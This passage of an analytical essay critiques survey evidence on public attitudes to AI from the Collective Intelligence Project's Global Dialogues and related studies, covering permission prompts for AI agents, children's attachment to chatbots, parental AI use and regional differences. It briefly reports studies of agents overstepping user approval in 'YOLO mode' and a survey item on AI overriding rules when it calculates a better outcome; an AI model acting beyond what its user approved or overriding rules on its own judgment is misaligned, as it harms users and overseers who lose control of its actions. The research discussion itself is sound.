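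Fatigue can have serious results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both problems. The paper counts only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

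Uninformative prompts are a problem even for experts. Someone who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval systems of many agents and finds that most prompts in commercial tools show only the raw command on a single line. For the electricity bill, the equivalent would be a request to "execute payment 4471", with no mention of the amount or how unusual it was.

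The same paper describes ways to ask less often, each with its own weakness:

- With an "always allow" setting, the user answers once, but the range of things the agent may do grows without the user noticing.
- An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan before it starts. The user sees the purpose of each step, though a plan can't mention problems that turn up later.
- In a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, the agent can act freely without reaching anything else. This depends on someone having set up the sandbox correctly, and it can't help with a real payment, which has to leave the sandbox to be of any use.

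Survey respondents accept the delay, but the evidence from coding suggests that many people don't accept constant requests in practice, even though they still want control. This is weak evidence about high-stakes decisions, because programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, and most of the requests they see concern small steps in a long task. Someone could sensibly let an agent edit code all afternoon and insist on approving every bank transfer. The survey and the behaviour conflict only if people also stop reading requests about money or medicine, which none of these studies tested.

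CIP could narrow this gap by having respondents supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day and then repeating its question about permission, so that they answer from experience. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a design. Its participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions, which included sorting their inbox, getting them to the airport and finishing their travel plans. One group had to allow or deny every action. In the second group, the assistant went ahead when it judged that an action fitted the request and asked when it was unsure. A third group set standing rules first. The session took about 15 minutes, half as long as a typical Global Dialogue.

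### Wanting to be asked while rating AI's decisions highly

In GD6, 38% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, while 80% want agents to ask first. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must hold both views.

The two views are compatible. In the question about representatives, respondents judge whether AI would make better decisions than the people who now make them, while in the question about agents, they consider giving up decisions they now make themselves. For example, someone who thinks parliament spends public money badly can believe that AI would do better and still refuse to let it spend their savings.

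Besides preventing bad decisions, asking permission gives the owner of the money the final say, which they may want even if the agent is usually right. A client likewise expects a competent accountant to check before moving funds. Similarly, few of the GD9 respondents who thought AI could make better community decisions wanted it to decide for them.

### The Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum

GD6 also informed the Industry-Wide Forum, a separate exercise with more time for discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened the forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, and CIP advised it. The lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, says the companies would learn what users want from agents, which would help them sell products as well as build trust and develop common standards.

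The Forum used Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of the public learns about a subject and discusses it before giving their views. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India took part in November 2025. They received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups on an AI-assisted online platform. Unlike respondents in a Global Dialogue, they could reply to one another directly.

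The published findings resemble those of GD6. Participants favoured agents for low-risk and repetitive tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. This is more useful to designers than a general preference for asking, because it identifies the final step as the time to ask. For example, an agent could compare electricity suppliers, fill in the forms and prepare the payment on its own, then ask once before signing the contract.

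Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also found that participants consistently prioritised knowing when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardised ones, but wanted the agent to learn about that culture from the user rather than infer it from location or language. The wish to be asked therefore applies to assumptions about the user as well as to payments.

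It is harder to tell whether discussion changed anyone's mind. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that participants indicated they were open to high-risk uses "in deliberation", which might suggest a change. But neither its summary nor Meta's gives percentages from before and after the discussions, and Meta refers readers to Stanford's full report for details. Their openness also came with conditions. A participant could reject an agent with free access to her bank account and accept one that needs her final approval without changing her mind, and might have given the same answers before the Forum began.

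Even a measured shift would need a comparison group. An earlier forum by Meta and Stanford, in October 2024, had one. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive AI agents should be, while 1,033 others completed both surveys without discussion. The summaries of the 2025 Forum mention no comparison group.

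The Forum provides some support for GD6, because it reached a similar result with a different method and better samples of two countries. The two are not fully independent, because CIP developed GD6 in close partnership with the Forum and was one of the organisations that checked the Forum's briefing materials. Any shared assumption about which trade-offs matter would therefore affect both.

### Turning the answers into tests

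The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wants developers to use these answers when they evaluate AI systems. Its Representative Agent Evaluation Framework tests AI models that stand in for a person or group, for instance by judging whether other agents are acting in that person's interests. A model receives a demographic profile and a question from the Global Dialogues, then predicts how people with that profile answered. CIP compares the prediction with the real answers. It also plans to check whether a model adjusts to new data instead of relying on stereotypes, and whether it can predict how a group's answers change after deliberation.

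This tests whether a model knows people's preferences, not whether it acts on them. A model could correctly predict that 80% of a group want agents to ask before spending money, and then pay the €310 bill without asking. The post on GD6 says the framework will also test how agents balance permission with speed. To test this, evaluators would need to give an agent a simulated bank account and a series of bills, and record when it asks, what it tells the user and whether it obeys a refusal.

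A group's answers are also a poor guide to one person's wishes. An agent that always asks because most people prefer to be asked will annoy some of the one in five who didn't choose that option. CIP partly recognises this difficulty, writing that a representative agent needs a way to decide when to act alone and when to ask its user for clarification. The Forum's participants preferred that the agent simply ask them, rather than predict their wishes from a profile.

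## Where respondents want AI to hold back or refuse

An agent that asks for permission still does whatever its user approves, but people may sometimes want AI to hold back even when the user wants to go ahead. The fullest evidence on this from the Global Dialogues concerns children who become emotionally attached to chatbots.

Take a ten-year-old boy who tells a chatbot every evening that it is his best friend. An adult who hears about this could make any of four judgements:

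- It is worrying.
- His parents or teachers should discourage it.
- The chatbot itself should decline, for instance by telling him that it is a computer program and can't be his friend.
- The law should ban companies from offering such chatbots to children.

An adult can accept one of these without accepting the others. Someone may worry about the boy but oppose a ban, because enforcing it could require every user to prove their age. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media's report on American teenagers, recommends that technology companies check ages and design for children's safety, that policymakers set enforceable safeguards, that educators teach digital literacy, and that parents set boundaries and talk with their children without judging them. It also advises against AI companions for anyone under 18.

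### Children

The Global Dialogues figures cover only worry and discouragement by adults.

| Judgement about children | Who would have to act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of emotional dependence | nobody | 87.4% |
| Fear of the effect on human relationships | nobody | more than 80% |
| Support for actively discouraging attachment | parents and schools | 73.1% |
| Wanting the AI to decline | developers | no figure in CIP's summaries |
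| Wanting a legal ban | legislators | no figure in CIP's summaries |

On its Index page, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 80.7% of respondents view AI as a valuable educational tool for children, and it sums up the public's position as "AI should be a tutor, not a friend". If the same people answered both questions, at least 68% both see AI's educational value and fear that children will become dependent on it.

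The slogan is CIP's interpretation of several separate answers, and it would be hard for a developer to apply. For example, a chatbot that helps a girl with fractions, remembers that she was upset about a test and praises her progress is behaving like a good tutor, but this behaviour could also make her fond of it.

It is also unclear what kind of AI respondents had in mind. In its article on emotional support, the Collective Intelligence Project says that more than 80% agree that AI *companions* are valuable educational tools, and calls this the most accepted use it measured. If the questionnaire used the word "companions", most respondents see some value in products that also worry them, but if it said only "AI", they may have been thinking of a program for practising maths.

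According to the article, over 70% of respondents want schools and parents to discourage children's attachment to AI. The Index page doesn't specify who should discourage it. This finding doesn't show that respondents want a chatbot to refuse a child's affection. They might want it to refuse, to answer kindly and suggest calling a friend, or to carry on as usual while parents limit the child's time with it. Some might oppose a refusal because a girl who tells a chatbot that she loves it may be about to tell it that her classmates bully her, and a cold reply could end the conversation.

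CIP describes the result as overwhelming support for "institutional intervention", which goes too far because parents are not an institution. If the question grouped schools with parents, as the article does, respondents who wanted parents, but not schools, to step in had no clear option. At least 14% of respondents fear dependence but don't support active discouragement. Some of them may object to schools getting involved, while others may expect teenagers to ignore the advice or do the opposite.

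People seem to worry less about adults than about children. Banks reports that in the first three rounds, 55% were concerned about forming intimate connections with AI, compared with the 87.4% who fear emotional dependence in children. One question is about intimacy and the other about dependence, but a gap of 32 percentage points is large.

Little research shows whether the fear for children is justified. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* reports that only 5.26% of the research in a review of documents from 2020 to 2025 explored AI's effects on attachment and on how children form relationships. Common Sense Media found that a third of teenagers had chosen AI companions over people for serious conversations. That doesn't show that they depend on chatbots, since a boy with an embarrassing medical question, for example, may have good reasons to ask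 a chatbot first.

The Global Dialogues also can't include children's own views, because Prolific's panel is for adults. For *Talking to machines* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children about their experiences with AI assistants and companions. Such surveys are a useful complement, since a 15-year-old may know better than most adults whether a teacher's warning would change anything.

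### Older people

Only 12.6% of respondents said that the risks of using AI to help an older person experiencing loneliness generally outweigh the benefits, according to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). Nearly a third said that it depends entirely on the individual. CIP's article doesn't report how the remaining 55% or so answered. They may have thought that the benefits outweigh the risks, or had no opinion, so the share who approve is unknown.

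CIP concludes that the public sees AI as a threat to children's development but as a possible comfort for older people. However, the two questions differ in more than the person's age. The question about older people mentioned a problem AI might relieve and asked respondents to weigh benefits against risks, while the question about children concerned a single harm. Someone could fear that a lonely child will become dependent on a chatbot and still think the child is better off with it. For a fair comparison, CIP could ask half the respondents about a lonely 12-year-old and the other half the same question about a lonely 80-year-old.

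Some difference would probably remain. A child is still learning how friendships work, while a widower of 80 has had decades of practice and can decide for himself how to spend his evenings. But older people differ widely, so "it depends on the individual" is a sensible answer. A housebound man with a sharp mind may enjoy the conversation. A woman with dementia may take the chatbot for her late husband, and her family might want it to stop responding as him.

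The main figures for children and older people, 87.4% and 12.6%, add up to 100%. This may well be a coincidence, but someone could also have calculated one figure from the other by mistake. CIP could rule this out by publishing the full set of answers to both questions.

### Parents and non-parents

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports that 54.5% of parents use AI companions, compared with 42.2% of non-parents, and calls this a "Parent Paradox". CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* adds that parents have "less-stringent views on children's use of AI" but gives no figures for this, and the Index page leaves the claim out.

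The gap in companion use between parents and non-parents is 12.3 percentage points. If half of about 1,000 respondents were parents, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But parents and non-parents differ in many ways besides having children, and those differences could explain the gap.

Age may hide part of the gap between parents and non-parents. In GD6, younger respondents were more likely than older ones to use AI daily. Non-parents are probably younger on average, so one would expect them to use AI companions more than parents do. Comparing parents with non-parents of the same age might therefore widen the gap. Age could explain the gap only if companion use follows a different pattern from general AI use, for example if it peaks among people in their late thirties, many of whom have children.

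The mix of countries could explain much more. Suppose there are 100 respondents from each of two countries. In country A, 70% of people use AI companions, and 60 of the 100 respondents are parents. In country B, 30% use them, and 30 respondents are parents. Within each country, parents and non-parents are equally likely to use companions.

| | Country A | Country B | Both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
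| Parents | 42 of 60 use companions (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 51 of 90 (57%) |
| Non-parents | 28 of 40 (70%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 49 of 110 (45%) |

The combined figures show a gap of 12 points, almost the same as CIP's, although having children makes no difference in either country. A gap like this appears when the countries with more parents in the sample are also those where more people use AI companions.

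The size of each round makes this hard to check. Hadfield and Konya's totals for GD4 give an average of about 18 respondents per country, too few to compare parents with non-parents in most countries. CIP could instead use a statistical model that estimates the effect of parenthood while holding region, age and sex constant.

The word "companion" could also contribute to the gap. A father who asks a chatbot for a new bedtime story every night might say he uses an AI companion, and people without children have less reason to ask for bedtime stories.

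If the parents CIP surveyed are less strict than non-parents, it may be because they use AI more. Non-parents who use it equally often would then be just as relaxed. In a global survey by UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, parents who regularly used AI had a more positive view of its effect on children, according to Digital Watch's workshop report *WS #376 Elevating Childrens Voices in AI Design*. But people's views could also affect how much they use AI, since those who see little danger in it are more likely to use it.

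The UNICRI survey also found that parents often don't know how their children use AI for personal purposes. Some parents may be lenient because they picture their children doing homework with it.

The figures aren't a paradox in any case. A parent who drinks wine but doesn't give it to a child isn't being inconsistent. And if parents are less strict than other people about children's use of AI, as CIP says, their opinions fit their own behaviour.

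### Few questions about what the AI itself should do

The Collective Intelligence Project had planned to include scenarios in every round to inform how models respond. Banks mentions AI personality, end-of-life care and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot) as subjects of the dialogues, but gives no questions or results for them.

CIP's summaries don't include any questions about whether an AI should refuse a particular request, though the full questionnaires may contain some. The table shows the closest published questions, all paraphrased except the one on emotional bonds.

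| Subject | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and authorities | Should an AI system override them if it calculates a better outcome? | 28% agreed |
| Disagreeing with the user | Should AI challenge inaccurate statements? | 77% of users said yes |
| Claiming feelings | Would statements of empathy be a convincing sign that an AI is conscious? | 36.5% found them somewhat or very convincing |
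| Emotional bonds | "How acceptable is it to form an emotional bond with AI Chatbots?" | no result in CIP's summaries |
| Local norms | none in CIP's summaries | – |

The question about overriding rules comes closest to asking when AI should hold back. In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 28% of respondents agreed with overriding rules. It isn't clear how many of the other 72% disagreed and how many were undecided.

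We can infer little from this result about when respondents want AI to refuse, because refusing can mean defying an authority. If a government orders an AI system to identify protesters from photographs, the system overrides that government by refusing. Someone who wants AI to follow established rules might want it to obey, or might think the order breaks those rules. The question also concerns an AI that acts on its own calculation, whereas most refusals respond to a user's request.

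The figure comes from a list that contains at least one doubtful number. In that list, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. That is about 20 points above CIP's other figures for a very similar question and equals its figure for trust in chatbots, so the two questions may be mixed up in the list.

Respondents gave clearer guidance on inaccurate statements, which 77% want AI to challenge, but correcting a user is different from refusing a request. If a user wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous and asks for a leaflet warning people against it, the survey question doesn't cover whether the chatbot should write the leaflet.

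A developer could infer from Agnew's figures that a chatbot's expressions of empathy may mislead a substantial minority, but not whether people would object to them. Some users may want a chatbot to say that it missed them, even though they know it didn't. A chatbot could instead say openly that it has no feelings and still help the one in five who would rely on AI support that isn't "genuine".

The question about emotional bonds comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, which describes a test of how well AI models predict a group's answers. The percentages there are illustrative, not survey results. The same example includes questions about bonds with pets and fictional characters, which would make a useful comparison. People who accept a bond with a character in a novel but object to one with a chatbot must object to something other than its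 being one-sided. But the chatbot question is about how people behave, so a developer would still have to guess what the chatbot should do.

Other projects have asked more directly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries imagined instructing an AI how to behave and described, in their own words, the traits it should consistently show. The answers averaged 40 words, and the paper treats them as first thoughts rather than considered positions. An open question like this shows what people think of without prompting, but many respondents won't mention refusals.

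In a forum with Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 1,545 people the narrower question of which human traits should be off-limits for chatbots. The lab reported on the forum in April 2024. Because the answers concern the chatbot's own conduct, a developer can apply them more easily than a general worry about attachment.

CIP has also produced detailed criteria outside the Global Dialogues. According to its review of 2025, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what counts as political bias in AI, which led to 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the replies. CIP developed its tests for suicide risk, child safety and psychotic symptoms with mental health professionals and an organisation called The Human Line Project. Professional advice makes sense where a bad reply could lead to a death, but the public could still help to decide less urgent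 questions, such as whether a chatbot may call itself a child's friend.

A future round could show respondents the boy's message and several possible replies. In one, the chatbot could say that he is its best friend too. In another, it could say that it enjoys their conversations but is a computer program, and ask about his friends at school. In a third, it could decline to talk about friendship. The survey could randomly set the boy's age at 8, 13 or 17. Respondents could mark every reply they find acceptable, then say whether the law should require the one they prefer. Their answers would distinguish people who want the AI to decline from those who want a ban, and show how old the boy must be before people accept an affectionate reply.

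### Rules for minors

Legislators and companies have gone ahead without such answers. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US legislatures this year, 16 of which became law, and lists emotional dependence among the harms that concern researchers and journalists. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. These reminders resemble the discouragement that 73.1% of respondents support, but the product has to provide them, and the chatbot can still return a child's affection in between. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That is closer to Common Sense Media's advice than to anything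 CIP's respondents are known to have supported, and a similar rule for all chatbots could also block the tutoring that 80.7% value. A product that respondents would call a companion may also fall outside the rules for companions, since eSafety warns that its own use of the term "AI companion" doesn't necessarily reflect a service's obligations under Australian law.

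## Where countries and regions differed

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports that its respondents differed most on how AI affects personal relationships, with agreement ranging from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. CIP says this variation "proves that top-down, universal AI governance will fail".

### How CIP measures divergence

CIP uses "divergence" to mean how much agreement with an answer differs between segments, such as regions or religions. Its posts give divergence scores without explaining how they are calculated, so it's unclear exactly what a score means.

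A divergence of 0.3 would be moderate if CIP uses the range, which is the highest figure minus the lowest. It would be very large if CIP uses the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average and can't exceed 0.5 for percentages. For example, if 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of people in four regions agree with a statement, the range is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.22.

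Agnew measured divergence in responses to whether an AI had ever seemed conscious or truly understood the respondent's emotions. The score was 0.327 among the "skeptics", who said no, and 0.239 among the "believers", who said yes. She suggests that scepticism may depend on culture or religion, while the experience of AI consciousness may be more universal.

The scores can't be the range or standard deviation of the poll results. If a region is ten points above average on "yes", it is ten points below average on "no", so each measure would be the same for both answers. Dividing either measure by the average share wouldn't explain the scores, because fewer people said yes and believers would therefore get the higher score.

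The scores may instead come from votes on the explanations that respondents typed, in which case they measure how much regions disagreed about particular pieces of text. Agnew writes that sceptics tended to give categorical rejections. A blunt statement that machines can never be conscious may divide people more than a remark about helpful feedback, even if their opinions on the two subjects vary equally.

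The platform's predictions could also explain part of the difference. About 371 people said yes and 652 said no. If each group voted only on its own explanations, the model had fewer votes from believers and may have pulled their regional figures closer to the average. That would lower their measured divergence even if believers in different regions disagreed as much as sceptics did.

### Why the contrasts are between regions

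A round of 1,000 people in 60 countries averages about 17 respondents per country. With so few, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so the survey could easily find 30% or 70% agreement in a country where half the people agree. Most of the contrasts CIP reports are therefore between regions.

*Beyond the Hype*, an entry in CIP's Global Dialogues Challenge, tried to compare countries by sorting people's written answers by theme, scoring their emotional tone and combining the results into four national indices. It reports a correlation of 0.69 between a country's UN Human Development Index score and how much its respondents wrote about rules, regulation and fairness. It concludes from this that public concern moves from jobs to ethics as countries develop.

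A pattern across many countries can be real even when no single country's score is reliable, because random errors usually weaken a correlation rather than create one. But consistent differences in how people write can create one. The project also scored how complex and wide-ranging the answers were, and that score correlated even more strongly with human development (0.75). People in richer countries may just have written longer answers that covered more subjects, including regulation. The evidence that worries about jobs decline with development is weaker, with a correlation of −0.33.

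Regional results draw on more respondents than country results, but they can hide differences between countries. Prolific sets no country quotas where its panel is small, so a "Central Asian" result could come mainly from Kazakhstan in one round and Uzbekistan in the next.

### The gap between Central Asia and Central America

If a sample of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about ten would come from Central Asia, which has about 1% of the world's people. About 22 would come from Central America, which has a little over 2% if CIP follows the UN in counting Mexico as part of it. The actual numbers could be quite different, because CIP's sample only partly matches the population of the world's regions. CIP doesn't report in its article how many people answered in either region.

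If the percentages come from a poll, they give a clue to how many people answered. Ten respondents can't produce 13%, because each person counts for 10%. The smallest groups that can are eight people, of whom one agrees, and 15 people, of whom two agree. Producing 88% also takes at least eight people, of whom seven agree.

The table shows how precise the figures would be for several group sizes. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. The larger groups show how precise the figures might be if CIP combined three rounds, as it did for some other results in the same article.

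| Region | Respondents | Number who agree | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 8 | 1 | 2–47% |
| Central Asia | 15 | 2 | 4–38% |
| Central Asia | 30 | 4 | 5–30% |
| Central America | 8 | 7 | 53–98% |
| Central America | 25 | 22 | 70–96% |
| Central America | 75 | 66 | 79–94% |

With eight respondents in each region, the true gap could be from about 26 to 90 points. With 15 in Central Asia and 25 in Central America, it could be from about 44 to 87 points. These intervals account for chance but not for the bias of an online panel.

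If the figures come from an open question instead, they are even less certain, because the platform would have predicted almost all the votes behind them.

CIP also doesn't quote the statement people agreed with, and says only that it was about AI's social impact on personal relationships. The 13% might mean that few Central Asian respondents think AI improves relationships, or that few think it damages them.

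### Why the widest gap is exaggerated

CIP chose this contrast because it was the largest in its data. The widest gap found across many groups and questions is usually larger than the real difference, because a gap is more likely to be the widest if chance pushed one group's figure up and the other's down.

Suppose that a survey has eight respondents in each of eight small regions, and that exactly half of each region's population agrees with any given statement. On any one question, there is about an 8% chance that agreement among respondents will still differ by at least 75 points between the highest and lowest regions, such as 88% in one and 13% in the other. Over 20 unrelated questions, the chance of at least one such gap is about 82%.

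CIP had 230 population segments to choose from in GD4, according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. These segments overlap, since one person can count towards a region, a language and an age group, so they don't provide 230 independent chances of an extreme result. But they still provide far more chances than eight regions do.

Central Asia and Central America probably do differ on this question, though probably by less than 75 points. Central America probably had more than eight respondents, and if it had 25, chance alone would hardly ever turn a true figure of 50% into 88%.

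CIP could check this gap by asking the same question again and comparing only these two regions. The second result would not be exaggerated by choosing the widest gap. CIP could also withhold figures for groups below a minimum size, or use a statistical model that moves estimates for very small groups towards the average. The model would make small regions look more alike than they are, so CIP would need to publish the uncertainty as well.

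### AI consciousness in Arabic-speaking regions and Southern Europe

Agnew reports that "Arabic-speaking regions" categorically rejected AI consciousness, while Southern European regions were open to the idea. She calls this one of the sharpest cultural divides in the data but gives no percentages.

Arabic-speaking countries have about 6% of the world's population and Southern Europe has just under 2%, so a round of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population would include about 60 from the first and 19 from the second. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between them could be about 26 percentage points. A difference between 20% and 60% would be fairly convincing, but one between 30% and 45% would not.

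The contrast also may not reflect different views about consciousness, since people could answer yes just because they had felt understood. A Spanish woman who felt understood after telling a chatbot about her divorce and an Egyptian man who uses one only to write invoices could answer differently even if they agree about whether machines have minds. To find out whether religion explains the divide, CIP would have to compare people of different religions within the same region, ideally with similar experience of chatbots.

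### Trust in companies and governments

The Collective Intelligence Project describes a "global map of confidence" in its post on GD6:

| Region | CIP's description | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | higher trust in AI companies, lower confidence in government | about one in three trust AI companies |
| Europe | more trust in public institutions and regulation, less in technology companies | – |
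| Africa and the Middle East | moderate trust in AI, strong desire for human oversight | – |
| North America | optimistic about innovation, sceptical about accountability | – |

About one in three Asian respondents trust AI companies, which is about average, since 34.6% of respondents worldwide do, according to Agnew. The Asian figure is the only number on the map, and it doesn't support the description next to it.

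Asia is also large enough to strongly affect the average. If half the respondents lived there and exactly a third of them trusted AI companies, trust elsewhere would have to be about 36%, slightly higher than in Asia, for the worldwide figure to reach 34.6%. CIP's description could still be right if "about one in three" means 37%, say, or if trust was unusually low worldwide in GD6. Asian respondents could also trust AI companies more than Europeans do but less than Africans do.

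The other descriptions don't clearly separate the regions. About 80% of all GD6 respondents preferred an agent that asks before it acts, so the desire for human oversight may be as strong elsewhere as it is in Africa and the Middle East. CIP describes North Americans as "split" between optimism about what AI will achieve and doubt that its makers will answer for their mistakes, but the same person can hold both views, so nearly all North Americans could agree with each other.

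In *How the World Lives with AI*, CIP promises that the full Index report will include regional breakdowns. Readers would need the number of respondents as well as the percentage for each one.

### Translation and answering habits

Even with enough respondents, regions can appear to differ because the same question means different things in different languages. The Global Dialogues used seven languages, too few to cover every national language of Central Asia as well as languages such as English and Spanish, so many Central Asian respondents probably answered in a second language. They may have understood the questions less precisely, and may be more educated than people who speak only Kazakh or Uzbek.

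Some English words have no exact equivalent in other languages. The Spanish *conciencia* and the Italian *coscienza* can mean either consciousness or conscience. A translator can avoid this ambiguity by using another phrase, but that phrase may suggest being awake or alert, which is easier to attribute to a machine. The English word "relationships" can suggest romance, while a translation may suggest family ties.

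People in different countries also use answer options differently. Survey researchers have found that Latin Americans are more likely than East Asians to agree with statements and to choose the ends of a scale, while East Asians more often choose the middle. Suppose half the people in each of two countries truly agree with a statement. If one in five people in the first country agrees with whatever the survey says, measured agreement there rises to 60%. If one in five in the second avoids taking a position, it falls to 40%. The result is a 20-point gap between countries with no difference of opinion.

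This could account for part of Central America's 88%. To test it, CIP could show half the respondents in each region the statement "AI improves personal relationships" and the other half "AI harms personal relationships". If large majorities of both halves agree with the statement they see, a high figure in that region reflects how people answer surveys more than what they think about AI.

Comparing answers to different questions within one country avoids some of the problem, because people bring the same answering habits to each question. If Mexican and Japanese respondents both trust chatbots more than AI companies, a general tendency to agree can't easily explain either result. Such comparisons can also show that two countries with very different levels of trust rank the same institutions highest and lowest.

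### What larger surveys found

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. With about 1,000 respondents in each country, their survey can give much more precise national figures than the Global Dialogues. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39% of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. It defines trust as a willingness to rely on AI, for example by using its output or giving it information.

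The samples are so large that chance can't explain the 18-point gap. People in emerging economies also used AI more, felt more positive about it and had more confidence that industry would develop it in the public interest. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for age and education. These differences suggest that AI offers greater relative benefits in emerging economies, where people may see it as a way to advance economically.

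The pattern doesn't follow CIP's regions closely. China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates showed it most strongly. The last four are in Africa or the Middle East, where CIP describes trust in AI as only moderate. Norway, Switzerland and Latvia had comparatively high trust for advanced economies, so attitudes also vary within Europe. A country's wealth seems to be a better guide to trust in AI than its continent, though still a rough one.

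The results also show why researchers should ask about trust in AI and beliefs about its consciousness separately. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries most favourable to AI, yet Agnew reports that Arabic-speaking respondents categorically rejected AI consciousness. People can rely on a tool without thinking it has a mind, and some may trust it more because they think it doesn't have one.

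A large sample can still be unrepresentative. In the Melbourne study, 80% of respondents in emerging economies used AI regularly, but in Gallup's random samples a year and a half later, only about 20% of Nigerians had ever used it. Some of that difference may come from how the surveys define AI, but the Melbourne sample must include far too many AI users in at least some of these countries.

Online surveys could exaggerate the gap in trust between advanced and emerging economies. In a rich country where nearly everyone is online, a survey reaches many people who distrust technology, but in a poorer country it may reach mainly people with good phones, higher incomes and an interest in new tools. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes trusted AI more. Adjusting for age and education removes only part of this difference in who is surveyed, since a Nigerian graduate who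 joins an online panel may differ from other Nigerian graduates of the same age.

*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, sorted the countries into three groups without using their opinions of AI. The average for the group with the most favourable view of AI is hard to interpret, because the group had only four countries and the people in it who evaluated AI were an unusually select part of the population, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt. That group was also the least optimistic about science, so a favourable view of AI doesn't simply follow from enthusiasm for science.

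The same study found substantial differences between countries within every group, so any regional average can mislead. If trust is 70% in one country and 30% in its neighbour, a regional figure of 50% matches neither, and it will change with the share of respondents from each country.

### East and West on intimacy with AI

YouGov's survey on AI companions had larger samples but covered fewer countries, with an average of about 1,650 respondents in each of six places. GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, quotes YouGov's Philippe Chan as saying that Western audiences largely see synthetic intimacy as a threat to human closeness, while Asian audiences seem increasingly ready to accept AI in their personal and physical lives.

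GMA Network also describes the product that most respondents rejected more specifically than AFP did, as an "AI intimacy doll", a much narrower category than a companion device. Someone who rejects a doll may still welcome a chatbot they can talk to about their day, so the result is a poor test of CIP's findings on companionship.

The survey also found large differences within countries. In Japan and Germany, the share of younger people who would consider a doll was nearly double the national average, so comparing a young sample from one country with an older sample from another could make an age difference look like a cultural one. The three Asian places, Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong, differ greatly in wealth and religion, and their results can't represent India or mainland China, where most of Asia's online population lives.

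### Does the variation prove that universal governance will fail?

CIP argues that communities have fundamentally different values about technology, relationships and appropriate boundaries, so a single set of rules imposed from above can't work. It concludes that only "collective intelligence approaches", the kind of public consultation it runs itself, can deal with these differences.

Its main example doesn't show a difference in values. Whether AI affects personal relationships is partly a question of fact, and the answer may depend on where people live. Suppose chatbots help many Central Americans write to relatives abroad, while few Central Asians have used them for anything personal. The two groups would give different answers about AI's effects even if they valued their families equally and wanted the same rules.

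People can also disagree about values and still accept a common rule. One person may approve of romance with a chatbot and another may find it repellent, but both could support a law against chatbots pretending to be human. The variation would be an obstacle only if a rule had to be the same everywhere, and large majorities in some places wanted it while large majorities elsewhere rejected it. CIP says similar splits emerged on regulatory boundaries, but its article gives no figures for them.

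By contrast, the Melbourne study by Gillespie and colleagues found similar views across countries. It found that 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, including majorities in almost every country, and clear majorities in all 47 countries supported international law and regulation. Overall, 87% wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation. People across countries had similar concerns about AI's risks, and in every country they trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effect on society.

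These results don't prove that universal governance would succeed. People who support an international law may have very different laws in mind. A Norwegian might want it to protect political speech from automated censorship, while a Saudi might want it to block content that offends religion. Both could support a law in the survey but reject each other's proposals. Governments might also fail to agree on a treaty or enforce it, even if their citizens wanted one.

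In its conclusion, CIP also treats "top-down" and "universal" as if they went together, but an international body could consult the public in every country before adopting a universal rule. Some common rules might be popular, since about 80% of GD6 respondents preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings. The regional breakdown of that figure would be more useful for this argument than the widest gap in the data.

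The evidence suggests that views of AI differ enough between countries that developers and legislators should not assume that what Americans or Europeans accept will suit everyone. This matters most for rules about intimacy, religion and family life, where a common safety standard could leave room for local choices. For example, every country could require chatbots to disclose that they are machines but set its own age limit for romantic role play.

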